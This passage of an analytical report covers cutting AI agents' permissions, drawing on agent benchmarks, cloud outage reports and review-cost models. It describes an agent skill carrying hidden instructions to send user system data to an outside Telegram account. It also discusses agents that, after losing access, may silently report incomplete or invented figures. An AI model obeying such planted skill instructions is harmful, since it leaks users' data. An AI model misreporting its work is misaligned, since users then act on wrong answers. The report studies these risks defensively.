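However, the test conditions in *Progent* made tasks easier to complete in two ways. The agent could always use harmless read-only tools. The test also simulated a careless user who approved every request for broader rules, so the agent could quickly regain any access the initial rules had wrongly withheld. When the researchers froze the initial rules instead, agents completed fewer tasks. The results are good evidence for limits that someone can promptly loosen, but weaker evidence for fixed limits.

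### Cutting only what a test shows to be unnecessary

A more cautious approach is to remove an action, run the task again and see whether it still works. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for agent skills, which can contain both code and written instructions. One real skill tracks periods of concentrated work and charts them. It also includes instructions for the agent to collect information about the user's computer and send it to an outside Telegram account, which isn't needed to draw the chart.

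Their software treats an action as over-privileged if the user's request doesn't authorise it or if the task succeeds without it. It tests the second condition by running the skill again without the action. The task counts as successful if the new run keeps the main steps and effects the user asked for and the result still meets the user's goal, even if it isn't identical.

The software then changes the skill so that these actions run only when a task requires them. Over-privileged actions fell by 88.56%, and the agents could still complete the legitimate work in every task evaluated. This is encouraging but unsurprising, because the software had already checked whether the work could be done without those actions. Removing permissions because they haven't been used recently doesn't involve that check.

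Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply a similar test in *Aletheia* to the permissions requested in a code repository's instructions for agents. Their software removes one permission at a time and classifies it as unnecessary for the task if the resulting work still passes its tests.

Testing permissions by removing them one at a time can be misleading when one can substitute for another. In Yang and colleagues' tool-choice scenarios, any of six tools could complete the task alone. Removing one tool at a time would make all six look unnecessary, though the agent needs at least one of them.

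### Training an agent to use less

If an agent can learn to do the same work with less authority, some of the losses above may come from how it works rather than from what the work requires. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, by rewarding completed work and penalising actions that went beyond what the task required. They didn't give the trained agent a smaller set of permissions.

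On 500 tasks not used in training, the share that the model completed without excess authority rose from 64.36% before training to 98.48% after. The share it completed with or without excess authority also rose, from about 69% (judging by the paper's other figures) to 99.27%, so the model didn't become safer merely by refusing to work.

Much of the improvement probably comes from the set-up. The researchers generated the training and test tasks from similar templates, so the model may simply have become better at tasks of this kind. They also trained it three times with different random starting points and chose the best run. On a smaller test, that run scored 97.63%, while the other two scored about 86%.

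Models seem worse at deciding permissions in advance. Tu and Tu cite AuthBench, a test in which models choose the permissions for a coding task before it starts. Leading models withheld access the task needed and also granted unnecessary access. A model that chooses its own permissions can therefore cause breakage and still have excess permissions.

### Which cuts cost the most, and why the studies disagree

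The table groups the main results by what the researchers cut. The rows use different tasks and measures, so the numbers are only a rough guide to which cuts are worse.

| What was cut | Study | Effect on the agent's work |
|---|---|---|
| Whole permissions, chosen for each task | Noyan | 14% to 21% of tasks would lack something they need, at the recommended setting |
| One half of a risky pair, across a department | Noyan | 6% to 31% of tasks blocked in three departments, none in three others |
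| Root | Davidovich and colleagues | Success fell by 7.2 to 15.3 points in four model and harness pairings |
| Root, most file writing and most network access | Davidovich and colleagues | Success fell by 7.1 to 18.3 points across twelve agents |
| Whole tools, chosen for each task | *Progent* | Completion fell by more than with limits on arguments |
| Arguments, with broader rules on request | *Progent* | Little or no loss of completion |
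| Single actions tested beforehand | Wu and colleagues | No loss in the tasks evaluated |

Broad cuts that ignored the task harmed agents' work the most, and narrow cuts fitted to the task did little harm. None of these tests separated the effect of removing write operations from the effect of limiting which resources an agent can reach. Davidovich and colleagues applied the file and network limits together. Adding these limits after removing root access reduced success by at most another 2.7 points across the four pairings, but for Grok 4.5 in Grok Build it raised the cost of the 89 tasks from $81.59 to $123.49.

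The sharpest disagreement is between *Progent*, which found almost no loss, and Davidovich and colleagues, who found a loss for every agent. The difference probably comes more from the restrictions than from the agents. *Progent* used rules that were specific to each task and could expand when the agent needed more permissions, while Davidovich and colleagues applied the same policy to every task, including seven that it made impossible.

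The agents also received different information about refusals. In *Progent*, the error message explained why the system had refused the call and encouraged the agent to continue with the user's task. Davidovich and colleagues didn't tell agents about the policy, so the agents saw only ordinary system errors when it blocked them. A clear explanation plausibly keeps an agent from retrying a call that can never succeed, but neither study tested this by changing only the message.

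The results of *Progent* and Noyan are harder to reconcile, since both used a model to predict a task's needs from the request. They may differ partly because Noyan counted a task as restricted if even one needed permission was missing, with no chance to ask for it later. The agents in *Progent* could ask, and they always got what they asked for. If a real user took an hour to answer, or refused, *Progent*'s results might look more like Noyan's.

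There is also evidence that task-specific protection can make agents less successful and less efficient. Davidovich and colleagues cite CaMeL, a 2025 system that enforces a fixed security policy on an agent's actions. It reduced success by several percentage points and used 2.8 times as much text processing.

### What breakage looks like

The least harmful form of breakage is an open error, where the agent stops and says what it couldn't do. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often did this after temporary faults in the tool-choice test by Parkinson and colleagues. Stopping can even be the right result, as in some of Tu and Tu's tasks, which require the agent to hand the problem to a person, with evidence for why it needs help.

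Davidovich and colleagues found that most of the additional failures under restriction were timeouts and wrong solutions rather than early stops, though the proportions varied between models. They classified failed runs by duration. A run that used at least 95% of the allowed time counted as a timeout, and one that ended unusually quickly for its task counted as an early stop. They counted nearly all the others as wrong solutions.

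Timeouts are fairly easy to notice, because the agent delivers its work late or not at all. They can also be expensive if the agent spends the time repeating calls that the system will never allow. Some agents look for another way to finish the task after a refusal.

Having to ask a person for permission can also be a form of breakage. At the setting Noyan recommends for RoBERTa, an agent that did 300 tasks a week would lack a needed permission in about 63 of them, and each of those tasks would either fail or require someone to grant the permission. The much lower 6% figure in *Progent* is a share of rule changes rather than tasks, and a single task can involve several changes.

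The most worrying outcome is finished work that looks correct but is wrong. An agent that can't read one of five sales databases might report the total from the other four without mentioning the gap, or invent a plausible number for the fifth. In a benchmark, a checking program would catch either error, but most agents in real use don't have one for every task, so the user may act on the wrong answer.

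The experiments don't measure how often agents mislead their users after a permission is cut. The share of "wrong solutions" isn't an estimate of this, because that group includes incomplete answers and honest mistakes as well as invented answers. Since the researchers sorted runs by duration, the group could also include an agent that worked for a normal length of time and then admitted it had failed.

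*Failure-transparent agents*, a 2026 benchmark cited in *CreepScope* (2026), tests what agents report after a tool fails. The checks used by Tu and Tu also suggest a way to detect some invented answers. They count even a correct answer as a success only if the agent read the relevant evidence first. In the sales example, the log would show a refused read of the fifth database and no successful one, so any figure the agent gave for it would be suspect.

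### From one task to a permanent cut

An agent can be properly restricted in each task and still hold too many permissions over time. *CreepScope* treats restriction within a task and restriction over time as separate properties. For example, an agent might get permission to write code for a morning's build fix, use it correctly and keep it for a year. Task scoping would withdraw the permission at the end of the morning, but unused-permission analysis would leave it in place until the build fix fell outside the observation window.

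The two methods also tend to break different kinds of work. A task-scoping system predicts which permissions each new task needs, so it can fail on ordinary work, but a mistake affects only that task. Mistakes in log-based removal mainly affect rare work and last until somebody restores the permission.

For this reason, the 7 to 18 points lost in the tests by Davidovich and colleagues probably overestimate the loss from log-based removal. Their policy was permanent in that it applied to every task, but they didn't base it on what the agents had used. If an agent regularly used root, its log would show that, and unused-permission analysis would keep its root access.

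However, a benchmark of this size can easily miss a rare failure. If one task in 200 needs a permission that the owner has removed, a random sample of 89 tasks has a 64% chance of including no such task.

The forms of breakage seen in the experiments are more likely to carry over than the rates. When an agent needs the missing permission, it will get a refusal much like those in the experiments, and it may retry, ask for help or produce a wrong answer. The large differences between models should also matter, so an owner who has seen one model work well under a restriction can't assume that its replacement will do the same.

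The advantage of narrow limits probably carries over too. If the GitHub assistant has written to only one repository, restricting its write permission to that repository would probably break less than removing the permission. The assistant could keep fixing builds there, but it couldn't write to a new repository if its user started one.

All of these experiments used benchmarks or prepared tasks. None followed a company's working agent before and after someone cut its permissions, which would be the best way to estimate the breakage from log-based removal. Such a study would need reliable records of what the agent did and on whose authority. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and found few documented deployments in which people could reliably trace an agent's important actions to a person, keep those actions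 within what that person had delegated, and contest them afterwards.

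## Which permission changes have broken production systems?

Companies that run large online services often publish detailed accounts of their outages, and several recent outages began with a change to permissions or credentials. The failures were mostly in ordinary software, so these accounts are only indirect evidence about agents. They also don't show how often such changes cause failures, because companies rarely write about permissions they removed without trouble. But they do describe, sometimes minute by minute, how a change caused unexpected damage.

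### Removals that blocked needed access

The incident most similar to automated permission reduction happened at Microsoft on 2 February 2026. Microsoft runs a recurring job that switches off anonymous access to its own storage accounts unless they explicitly require it. Anonymous access lets anyone read an account's files without a credential. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026), a data synchronization problem caused the job to switch off anonymous access to some accounts that did require it. These accounts held extension packages, which are small programs that virtual machines download during set-up. Customers in multiple regions had trouble creating virtual machines or adding more of them because the machines couldn't get the packages.

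Microsoft had started the rollout one region at a time, which should have contained the error, but a defect in its health assessment let it spread quickly to many regions. Monitoring detected failures in some regions at 18:29 UTC, 26 minutes after they began, but engineers didn't find and disable the job until 21:18. The early failures seem to have been easy to overlook, since a preliminary review in an earlier copy of Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) dated the outage from 19:46, and only the final review moved the start back to 18:03.

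Engineers tested the reversal in one region, then restored anonymous access region by region until about 00:30. This caused a second failure when many systems that had been waiting for the packages resumed at once. In two regions, they overloaded the service that manages software identities. Automatic retries added to the load, and expanding the service twice did not help. Engineers then removed all traffic from it and let the traffic back gradually. Service returned to normal at 06:05, twelve hours after the first failures.

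The outage also disrupted Copilot coding agent, GitHub's AI agent for writing software. The agent uses the same Microsoft virtual machines as customers' automated jobs, which were unavailable from 18:35 to 22:20 (GitHub, 2026). GitHub would normally have moved the work to another region, but the change had affected every region. The missing access belonged to the agent's infrastructure, so a review of the agent's own permissions would probably not have revealed the dependency.

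Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relationships, had a similar outage on 20 September 2023. It introduced an access policy as an extra layer of defence, but the policy blocked connections that the company's services needed, and some customers couldn't log in. MarTech's *Salesforce says an internal action caused service outage* (2023) reports that a Salesforce executive told customers on a call that the company had changed a permission it used to call AWS.

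iTnews' *Salesforce cloud outage caused by security change* quotes the company's root cause analysis on why testing missed the problem. Salesforce couldn't use its standard deployment pipeline for this change. The pipeline would have limited the change to a small number of services, whereas the policy took effect at a level that covered many systems.

Reversing the change didn't restore service immediately. According to Catchpoint's *The Link Between Early Detection and Internet Resilience* (2023), Salesforce detected the incident at 10:51 Eastern time and started the reversal by 11:33, but service wasn't fully restored until about four hours after detection. Catchpoint says its own monitoring found errors at 9:15, but it sells that monitoring, so it has an interest in making Salesforce look slow.

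In a smaller incident in February 2025, Microsoft accidentally removed a DNS record, an entry that directs traffic to the right address, while cleaning up temporary network routing (Microsoft, 2025). Some customers' sign-in systems still relied on the record. Most of these customers had to sign in manually, and some couldn't sign in at all. The record wasn't a permission, but many organisations would also describe removing excess permissions as a clean-up, and the case shows that a clean-up can remove something still in use.

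### A credential rotation that became a removal

Rotating a credential means replacing it and deleting the old one. The new credential is supposed to have the same permissions, but any program still using the old one loses all the access it provided.

*Cloudflare incident on March 21, 2025* (Jones, 2025) describes how this happened at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects internet traffic. Engineers were replacing the key that the front end of R2, Cloudflare's file storage service, used to reach the stored files. They left a setting out of the commands that install the key, so the new key went to a development copy of the front end instead of the live one. Eighteen minutes later, they deleted the old key, which the live front end was still using.

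For 67 minutes, all attempts to write files and about 35% of reads failed. Many Cloudflare products depend on R2, so image and video uploads also failed and customers' logs arrived late. No data was lost, and the service recovered as soon as engineers installed the new key in the right place.

Some functions kept working, which could have made the problem harder to notice. A cache, which stores recently used copies, still supplied many files, and requests to list files or look up their details succeeded. A test that only listed a folder in R2 would have passed throughout the outage. An agent's owner could miss a similar problem by checking that the agent can list its files without asking it to open or change one.

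The engineers had relied on general measures of availability to confirm the rotation, and could not easily see which key the live service was using. Cloudflare has since added part of each key's identifier to the logs. Staff must now find the new key in the storage system's logs before deleting the old one. That check would have prevented this outage, but it would be weaker for a credential shared by several programs, because the new key appears in the log as soon as one program has switched. Checking that nothing still uses the old key is safer.

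### An outage caused by granting access

Adding access can also break software, as it did in Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025. The company's chief executive called it Cloudflare's worst outage since 2019 (Prince, 2025, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*).

Cloudflare was moving certain database queries from a shared account to individual users' accounts to control access more precisely. As part of this, it gave users explicit access to some underlying tables they could already reach implicitly. Those tables then started to appear when users listed the database's contents.

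One program regularly ran a query for a list of columns to build a configuration file for detecting bots. The query didn't specify a database, because it had always returned columns from only one. After the change, the results included duplicates from the underlying tables, and the file doubled in size. The software that routes customers' traffic normally handled about 60 entries from this file, and it crashed when the new file exceeded its limit of 200.

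Engineers stopped generating new files, restored an earlier version and restarted the routing software. Core traffic was largely normal after about three hours, and all services were working again in just under six.

Customers on an older version of the routing software received wrong results instead of errors. Every request got a bot score of zero, so websites that used the scores to block bots would have blocked many real visitors. An agent that loses permission to see some databases could fail in a similar way if it receives a shorter list with no warning and treats it as complete.

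This outage began with a grant, but the grant was one step in a project to tighten access. Replacing one broad account with several narrow ones almost always involves new grants, and both the grants and the removals need testing.

### Why the causes were hard to find

Engineers spent much of each outage looking for the cause. Cloudflare's storage outage lasted 67 minutes, and engineers found the cause after 58. In the November outage, they took about two hours to become confident that the bot file was responsible, then restored most traffic in less than an hour. Microsoft took more than three hours to identify the job that had removed anonymous access.

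Delays and irregular symptoms misled people. Deleting Cloudflare's old key had no visible effect for about an hour, and errors then increased gradually. The engineers suspected that the new key was spreading slowly through the storage system. They created another key and again installed it in the wrong place.

In November, Cloudflare was gradually updating its database cluster and rebuilding the bot file every five minutes. Each new file could be good or bad, depending on which part of the cluster answered the query. The network therefore kept recovering and failing again, which made engineers suspect an attack. Gradual changes usually limit damage, but this one also made the cause harder to identify.

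A longer gap between a change and its effects can make the connection even harder to find. In December 2025, Microsoft had a ten-hour failure of Privileged Identity Management, a service that lets administrators activate powerful roles when they need them. Microsoft attributes the failure to a database configuration change that had already reached several groups of servers without causing errors. The change reached a busier group on a Friday evening, and customers noticed problems on Monday morning. When engineers reversed it that afternoon, they still hadn't connected it with the failure. If a permission is needed only once a year, the person investigating a failure may have to connect it with a change made many months earlier.

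On 12 February 2026, a change to authorization data in a networking system stopped many GitHub users in Europe, Asia and Australia from starting Codespaces, GitHub's online programming environments, with up to 90% of attempts failing. GitHub says its alerts detected the problem but were set at too low a severity, which delayed the response. It doesn't say whether the change added or removed access.

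### How far the outages apply to unused permissions

Log analysis would probably not have proposed most of these removals. Microsoft's virtual machines, Salesforce's services and Cloudflare's storage system were all using the access they lost, and unused-permission analysis normally keeps such access if the logs record its use. Microsoft's anonymous reads might have been an exception, because a request without an identity wouldn't appear in any role's usage history.

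The outages are therefore better evidence about broad security policies and credential changes than about log-based removal. They are also a poor guide to how soon log-based removal causes problems. Removing a permission in constant use tends to cause visible trouble quickly, but the permissions that log analysis wrongly removes are mostly ones that are seldom used, so problems may take longer to appear.

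The tests by D'Antoni and colleagues and by Yeboah-Duako and Datta come closer to measuring the risk for ordinary software. Both found little breakage, but their samples are too small to give a reliable failure rate.

### Which permissions are riskiest to remove?

Removing a permission is especially risky when the loss can go unnoticed until the permission is urgently needed. Disaster recovery is the clearest example, because a missing restore permission prolongs an outage.

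An owner could grant the restore permission only on request instead of permanently, but recovery would then depend on the system that handles requests. During the failure of Privileged Identity Management, some administrators couldn't activate their roles, while roles activated earlier continued to expire on schedule, so administrators could lose access and have trouble getting it back.

Decryption permissions are easy to underestimate because other permissions often depend on them. The teaching assistants in the AWS example needed one permission to download a file and another to use its encryption key. Without the key permission, the download permission would have been useless for encrypted files. If a key protects only old backups, nobody may notice that the permission is missing until they try to restore one. An administrator can give the permission back, but deleting the key itself may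 make the data permanently unreadable.

Software may need permission to delete data only late in a project, as some of the AWS roles studied by D'Antoni and colleagues did. An agent without that permission might leave old data behind, which costs money to store and may keep sensitive information longer than intended. This usually does less harm than deleting the wrong data, so removing the permission can be sensible even when it causes some breakage.

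Davidovich and colleagues measured losses after removing root access, which shows that some agents use administrative rights in ordinary work. But keeping these rights can also lead to outages. On 6 February 2025, Cloudflare staff handling a complaint about a phishing site accidentally disabled the front end of the whole R2 service, which was down for 59 minutes (Cloudflare, 2025).

The table applies this reasoning to agents. Except for the root-access result, the evidence comes from ordinary software or is inference.

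| Permission | Likely breakage after removal | When it would show | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access in constant use | Services can't communicate, or new machines can't start | Usually within minutes or hours | Two cases: Microsoft and Salesforce |
| Shared credentials | Everything that relies on the credential fails together | Usually within hours, or at the next use by a rarely active program | Partly one case: many Cloudflare products relied on one service's key. Inference for several agents sharing a key |
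| Listing and discovery | The agent treats an incomplete list as complete | At the next listing, perhaps without an error | One Cloudflare case in which added access changed a list. Inference for removals |
| Administration | The agent can't install software, change settings or make repairs | Immediately in routine work, otherwise at the next change or emergency | Measured for agents that lost root access. Inference for other administrative rights |
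| Deletion | Old data and unused resources accumulate | At the clean-up stage, or when someone notices the cost | Late use measured in a few AWS roles. Inference for the breakage |
| Decryption keys | The agent can reach data but can't read it | At the next read of encrypted data, possibly months later for backups | Inference |
| Rare scheduled jobs | The job fails or produces incomplete results | At the next run, up to a year later for annual work | Inference, supported by the arithmetic of observation windows |
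| Disaster recovery | The agent can't restore service, so an outage lasts longer | At the next recovery drill or real failure | Inference, with one related case: Microsoft's role-activation failure |

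## How can log findings and human judgement be combined?

AWS's Agentic AI Lens, a collection of guidance on building agents, argues that organisations need both automated analysis and human review. Software can check every agent role in every account every day, while people can supply context that the logs lack, including whether an agent's access still suits its job. The guidance warns that "automation alone produces findings no one acts on" and that purely manual reviews happen too rarely to catch drift in time.

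### The routine AWS recommends

Access Analyzer runs continuously on all agent roles. Another AWS service detects changes to the roles' policies and alerts the security team immediately. Each week, the team works through the new findings, starting with the most severe, and turns them into change requests. Formal reviews happen less often, at intervals that depend on the agent's risk. An agent that can change production data needs more frequent reviews than one that only looks up information.

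The weekly work is meant to keep findings from piling up. AWS lists treating them as merely informational as a common mistake, because the excess permissions then stay in place indefinitely. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* also warns against widening an agent's permissions whenever there is an access error, without checking whether the agent should have made that call. A company could easily remove permissions every week and grant new ones just as fast. It would therefore help if the people who handle the findings also saw the requests for more access.

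This is a vendor's advice about its own products, and AWS gives no measurements of how well the routine works. The methods plausibly work better together, because they lead to different mistakes. But the benefit depends on details AWS doesn't specify, such as which findings the agent's owner sees and what happens if the owner doesn't answer.

### Used or unused, justified or unjustified

A team that combines log analysis with human review needs to know what to do when the two disagree. The log shows whether the agent used a permission, and the owner decides whether the permission is justified. A permission is justified here if the owner can name current work or an emergency procedure that requires it.

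| Log | Owner | Action | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used | Justified | Keep it, and check whether the agent could manage with fewer resources | The log shows the use, and the owner confirms the purpose |
| Used | Unjustified | Find out what is causing the use, stop it, then remove the permission | The owner knows the purpose has gone, and the log shows which calls to trace |
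| Unused | Justified | Keep it and record the reason, or grant it only on request | The owner, because the log looks the same as it would for an excess permission |
| Unused | Unjustified | Remove it | Both methods |

Permissions that are used but unjustified take the most work. The use might come from an old task that nobody stopped, an agent that picks a stronger tool than it needs, or an intruder. The team can end the old task or change the agent's tools, but it should treat an intruder as a security incident and not wait for the next review.

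Agreement between log findings and human judgement strengthens the case for removing a permission only if the two are independent, and they may not be. If the owner calls a permission unjustified only because the screen shows "unused for 90 days", the team still has only the log evidence.

Owners will also often be unsure. Microsoft's *Review access to groups and applications in access reviews* describes reviews of people's access in which a reviewer can choose "Don't know" and the person keeps the access. That avoids breakage, but it leaves in place the permissions that nobody understands.

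### When is a cut worth the risk?

For an uncertain case, a team can compare the expected harm from keeping a permission with the expected cost of removing it. It should remove the permission if

*H* > *w* × *C*

*H* is the expected harm that removing the permission would prevent before the next review, *w* is the chance that the removal is wrong, and *C* is the expected damage if it is wrong. *H* doesn't depend on *w*, because removing a permission prevents its misuse whether or not the agent needs it.

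*H* is roughly the chance of misuse multiplied by the loss that would follow. Parkinson and colleagues similarly argue that agents should treat unused authority as having an ongoing holding cost, and that the cost of additional authority should depend on what the agent already holds. Breaking up a lethal trifecta makes the remaining permissions less dangerous, so the team should recalculate *H* after each cut.

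Excess permissions can also cause problems when nobody misuses them. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes a financial agent that checks customers' identities. No one had abused its tools, but the agent could do more than any single case required, and the access review contained no justification for this, which was a problem in the audit.

*C* varies widely between permissions, as the outages at Microsoft and Cloudflare suggest. It should also allow for the chance that the permission won't be needed before the next review.

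Suppose an agent has three permissions that it hasn't used for 90 days, each with a 0.5% chance of being misused in the next 90 days, and that misuse would cost $200,000. *H* is then $1,000 for each. Before looking at the log, the owner thought there was an even chance that the agent needed each one, so *w* is *q* / (1 + *q*), from the earlier formula. For the restore permission, *C* is the 2% chance of a database failure multiplied by the $500,000 cost of the longer outage. All the dollar figures are invented.

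| Permission | *w* | *C* | *w* × *C* | Best decision without asking | Most that a correct answer is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly report | 5% | $2,000 | $100 | Remove | $50 |
| Quarterly report | 27% | $2,000 | $540 | Remove | $270 |
| Database restore | 50% | $10,000 | $5,000 | Keep | $500 |

The last column shows how much the team should be willing to spend to find out whether the agent needs the permission. Without asking, it takes the cheaper option, which costs *w* × *C* or *H*. If it knew the answer, it would remove the permission at no cost when the agent didn't need it, and accept the risk *H* when the agent did. When *H* is less than *C*, as it is here, a correct answer is therefore worth

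min(*wC*, *H*) − *wH*

If asking an owner takes $100 of staff time, the team should remove the monthly permission without asking and ask about the other two.

Few teams will be able to estimate these numbers precisely. But rough guesses may settle many cases, and they show which unknown matters most. The rule can also justify removing a permission the agent needs, such as one for a yearly deletion that a person could do in an hour.

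### An agent with 20 permissions

A hypothetical agent manages a company's sales database and has 20 permissions, 8 of which it used in the past 90 days. Of the 12 unused permissions, 2 are needed for rare tasks (restoring the database and closing the annual accounts). One of the 8 used permissions is no longer justified, because it feeds a report that nobody reads. The agent therefore needs 9 permissions and has 11 too many.

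The table compares different ways of reviewing this agent. The idealised reviewer knows exactly which permissions the agent needs. The last column adds $1,000 of expected harm for every permission the agent keeps (including those it needs), $10,000 for wrongly removing the restore permission, and $2,000 for wrongly removing the accounts permission.

| Method | Excess permissions left | Needed permissions removed | Total errors | Expected cost |
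|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs alone | 1 | 2 | 3 | $20,000 |
| Idealised review alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | $9,000 |
| Both, with the idealised reviewer seeing only the 12 unused permissions | 1 | 0 | 1 | $10,000 |
| Both, with the idealised reviewer seeing all 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $9,000 |
| Review alone, with a reviewer who approves all access | 11 | 0 | 11 | $20,000 |
| Both, with a reviewer who approves all access | 11 | 0 | 11 | $20,000 |
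| Both, with a reviewer who approves every recommendation | 1 | 2 | 3 | $20,000 |

Logs can help a real reviewer, but they can't make an idealised review more accurate, because it has no errors by definition. Without logs, a reviewer with the same error rates as the students in the experiment by Baumer and colleagues would leave between two and three of the 11 excess permissions in place and remove about one of the 9 needed ones. That is slightly more errors than logs alone would make, though the students were reviewing a different kind of access.

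A reviewer who sees only the unused permissions has eight fewer decisions to make, but the agent is certain to keep its permission for the report that nobody reads. The owner can catch this with less work by reviewing the agent's tasks instead of each used permission. If the eight used permissions serve three tasks, the owner only has to decide whether each of those tasks still has a purpose.

A reviewer who approves everything can cause opposite errors, depending on the question on the screen. If the question is whether the agent should keep each permission, the reviewer leaves all 11 excess permissions in place. If it is whether to accept the software's recommendations, the reviewer removes the two permissions needed for rare work. With these invented error weights, the two outcomes are equally bad, although the first involves 11 errors and the second 3, so counting errors can be a poor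 way to compare review methods.

### Which findings should people see first?

IDPro, a professional body for identity specialists, recommends automation and risk-based prioritisation to reduce review fatigue. The specialists Baumer and colleagues interviewed also liked the idea of highlighting important decisions, so that reviewers could consider those carefully and move through the rest more quickly. But one warned that poor highlighting could draw attention away from the decisions that matter.

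*Evaluating Behavioral Context for Interpretable IAM Policy Risk Scoring in Cloud Environments* (Elsharkawy, October 2026) tested whether activity logs improve this kind of ranking. The study used 534 policy events from a dedicated AWS research account, covering 13 kinds of scenario, such as giving a role administrator rights or changing who can read a storage bucket. Each event had a reference score for how urgently an analyst should investigate it.

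Elsharkawy trained three models to predict the score. The first used 15 features of the policy, such as wildcards. The second added 13 features of the surrounding account, such as whether it contained administrator roles. The full model added 14 features from CloudTrail, including errors and whether the person had signed in with a second factor, such as a code from a phone. All three models add up a separate contribution from each feature, so an analyst can see why an event ranks highly.

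The rank correlation with the reference scores was 0.40 for the policy model, 0.57 with the account features and 0.97 with CloudTrail data. The average error fell by 74%, from 4.89 points for the policy model to 1.27 for the full model, on scores that ranged from 4.6 to 53.9.

Elsharkawy also compared 207 pairs of events that had the same policy and surroundings but different behaviour. The policy model necessarily gave both events in a pair the same score, while the full model ranked the suspicious one higher in 200 pairs. In one pair, attaching a policy with full administrator rights scored 16.32 when an established role did it through the AWS console with a second factor, and 24.11 when the request came from an unfamiliar program without a second factor, after failed attempts to explore the account's permissions.

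The next table shows how many of the 30 high-priority events an analyst would find by working down each model's list. The counts are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Events reviewed | Policy only | Policy and account | Policy, account and CloudTrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 7 | 10 |
| 25 | 20 | 20 | 24 |
| 50 | 23 | 30 | 28 |

CloudTrail data helped most when the analyst had time to review only a few events. An analyst who could review 50 events would have found two more high-priority ones without the data than with it.

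These results probably overstate the value of log data. The reference scores came from an algorithm that already took account of unusual sign-ins and the timing of activity, so a model with access to the logs was well placed to reproduce the scores. The study shows that the model could do this, but it does not show that human analysts would agree with the ranking or make better decisions. All the events also came from one test account.

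The study is more relevant to AWS's alerts on policy changes than to its weekly findings, because Elsharkawy ranked policy changes, not unused permissions. Some of the signals may also work less well for agents. For example, an agent normally signs in without a person present, so the lack of a second authentication factor wouldn't be suspicious.

A team could rank unused permissions by the value of asking. In the earlier example, all three permissions carry the same expected harm, so ranking by harm alone would not separate them. Ranking by the value of asking puts the restore permission first, because a mistake there would be serious and the log gives no evidence about whether the agent needs it. The team could remove permissions itself when the case is clear and a mistake would matter little, and send owners only the few cases that depend on their knowledge.

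### How often should the formal review happen?

AWS advises against using one schedule for all agents, and against reviewing permissions only once a year or after an incident. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends reviewing the access of agents and other software on the same cycle as people's. The book's main concern is that companies never review software's access at all. Companies could follow both recommendations by reviewing every agent on the shared cycle and risky agents more often.

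More frequent reviews also have drawbacks. Baumer and colleagues note that large organisations might not finish one review before the next begins. Some organisations run quarterly reviews when they only need annual ones, hoping that at least some of the reviews will get enough participation to pass an audit.

A simple model shows how the interval should depend on risk. Suppose a review costs *V* and finds every excess permission, *k* new ones appear each day, and each causes expected harm of *h* a day until the next review. With *t* days between reviews, an excess permission lasts *t*/2 days on average, so the daily cost is

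*V*/*t* + *kht*/2

This is lowest when

*t* = √(2*V* / (*kh*))

If a review costs $500, one new excess permission appears every 30 days, and each carries the $1,000 of expected harm per 90 days used earlier, the best interval between reviews is about 52 days. If the excess permissions are 1/25 as harmful, it is about 260 days. The best interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the harm, so an agent that is 25 times as risky needs only five times as many reviews.

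By this reasoning, an annual review could be enough for some harmless agents, despite AWS's warning. But in the model, excess permissions appear at a steady rate. In practice, a single change can give a harmless agent administrator rights at any time, so even a team that reviews an agent once a year needs the alerts.

### Do reviewers simply defer to the tool?

A common worry is that reviewers will follow the log findings without thinking. The company would then make the same mistakes it would make using log analysis alone, but with a person's approval on record.

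In Microsoft's access reviews, the system can recommend denying access to anyone who has been inactive for 30 days, and the reviewer can accept all the recommendations at once. According to Microsoft, the system sets these recommendations when the review starts and doesn't update them, so a person who returns to work during the review will still appear inactive. For reviews of applications, the system checks when the person last used the application, so a 30-day window misses most work done about once a quarter.

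Other companies ask for more caution. Okta's *Review campaigns* tells reviewers that its recommendations are for information only. But people may not read such warnings. One reviewer wrote on Microsoft's support forum, "Usually, I just accept recommendations" (Nair (2024), in *Accepting Recommendations on Access Review for Entra ID Access Packages*). This is only an anecdote, but it shows that the worry has some basis in practice.

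Automation bias is excessive reliance on automated output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes evidence from aviation and monitoring tasks that people follow a system's incorrect advice and overlook problems it fails to flag. In an access review, people with this bias would remove the permission for restoring the database and keep the one for the unread report.

The strength of automation bias seems to depend on who is deciding and what is at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and none in four. Several of the nine used paid online participants who had no knowledge of the task and no stake in it. The evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks similar to their usual work. The bias may therefore be less of a problem when an agent's owner reviews its permissions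 than when a manager unfamiliar with the agent does.

The specialists interviewed by Baumer and colleagues worried that reviewers would adopt preselected answers without thinking. In the experiment that followed, the students often overruled wrong answers, and there was no significant evidence that they relied more on the preselected answer for harder decisions. Unlike log findings, however, the preselected answers came without reasons.

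There is also evidence that software suggestions can considerably improve identity administrators' work. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025) tested a Microsoft agent that suggests changes to sign-in policies. They recruited 162 freelancers, most of whom reported more than three years of experience in identity management, and gave about half of them access to the agent's suggestions. The participants did four tasks in a simulated small organisation, with bonuses for speed and accuracy.

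| Task | Score without suggestions | Score with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Find two policies to merge | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Find missing security policies | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| Plan a phased introduction of a policy | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Add new users to existing policies | 0.49 | 0.76 |

Total accuracy was 48% higher with suggestions, and participants needed 43% less time to reach the same accuracy. But people who copied a good tool's suggestions without thinking would also score higher, so these results don't rule out deference. Bono and colleagues say they didn't measure over-reliance. All three researchers work for Microsoft, and none of the tasks involved removing unused permissions.

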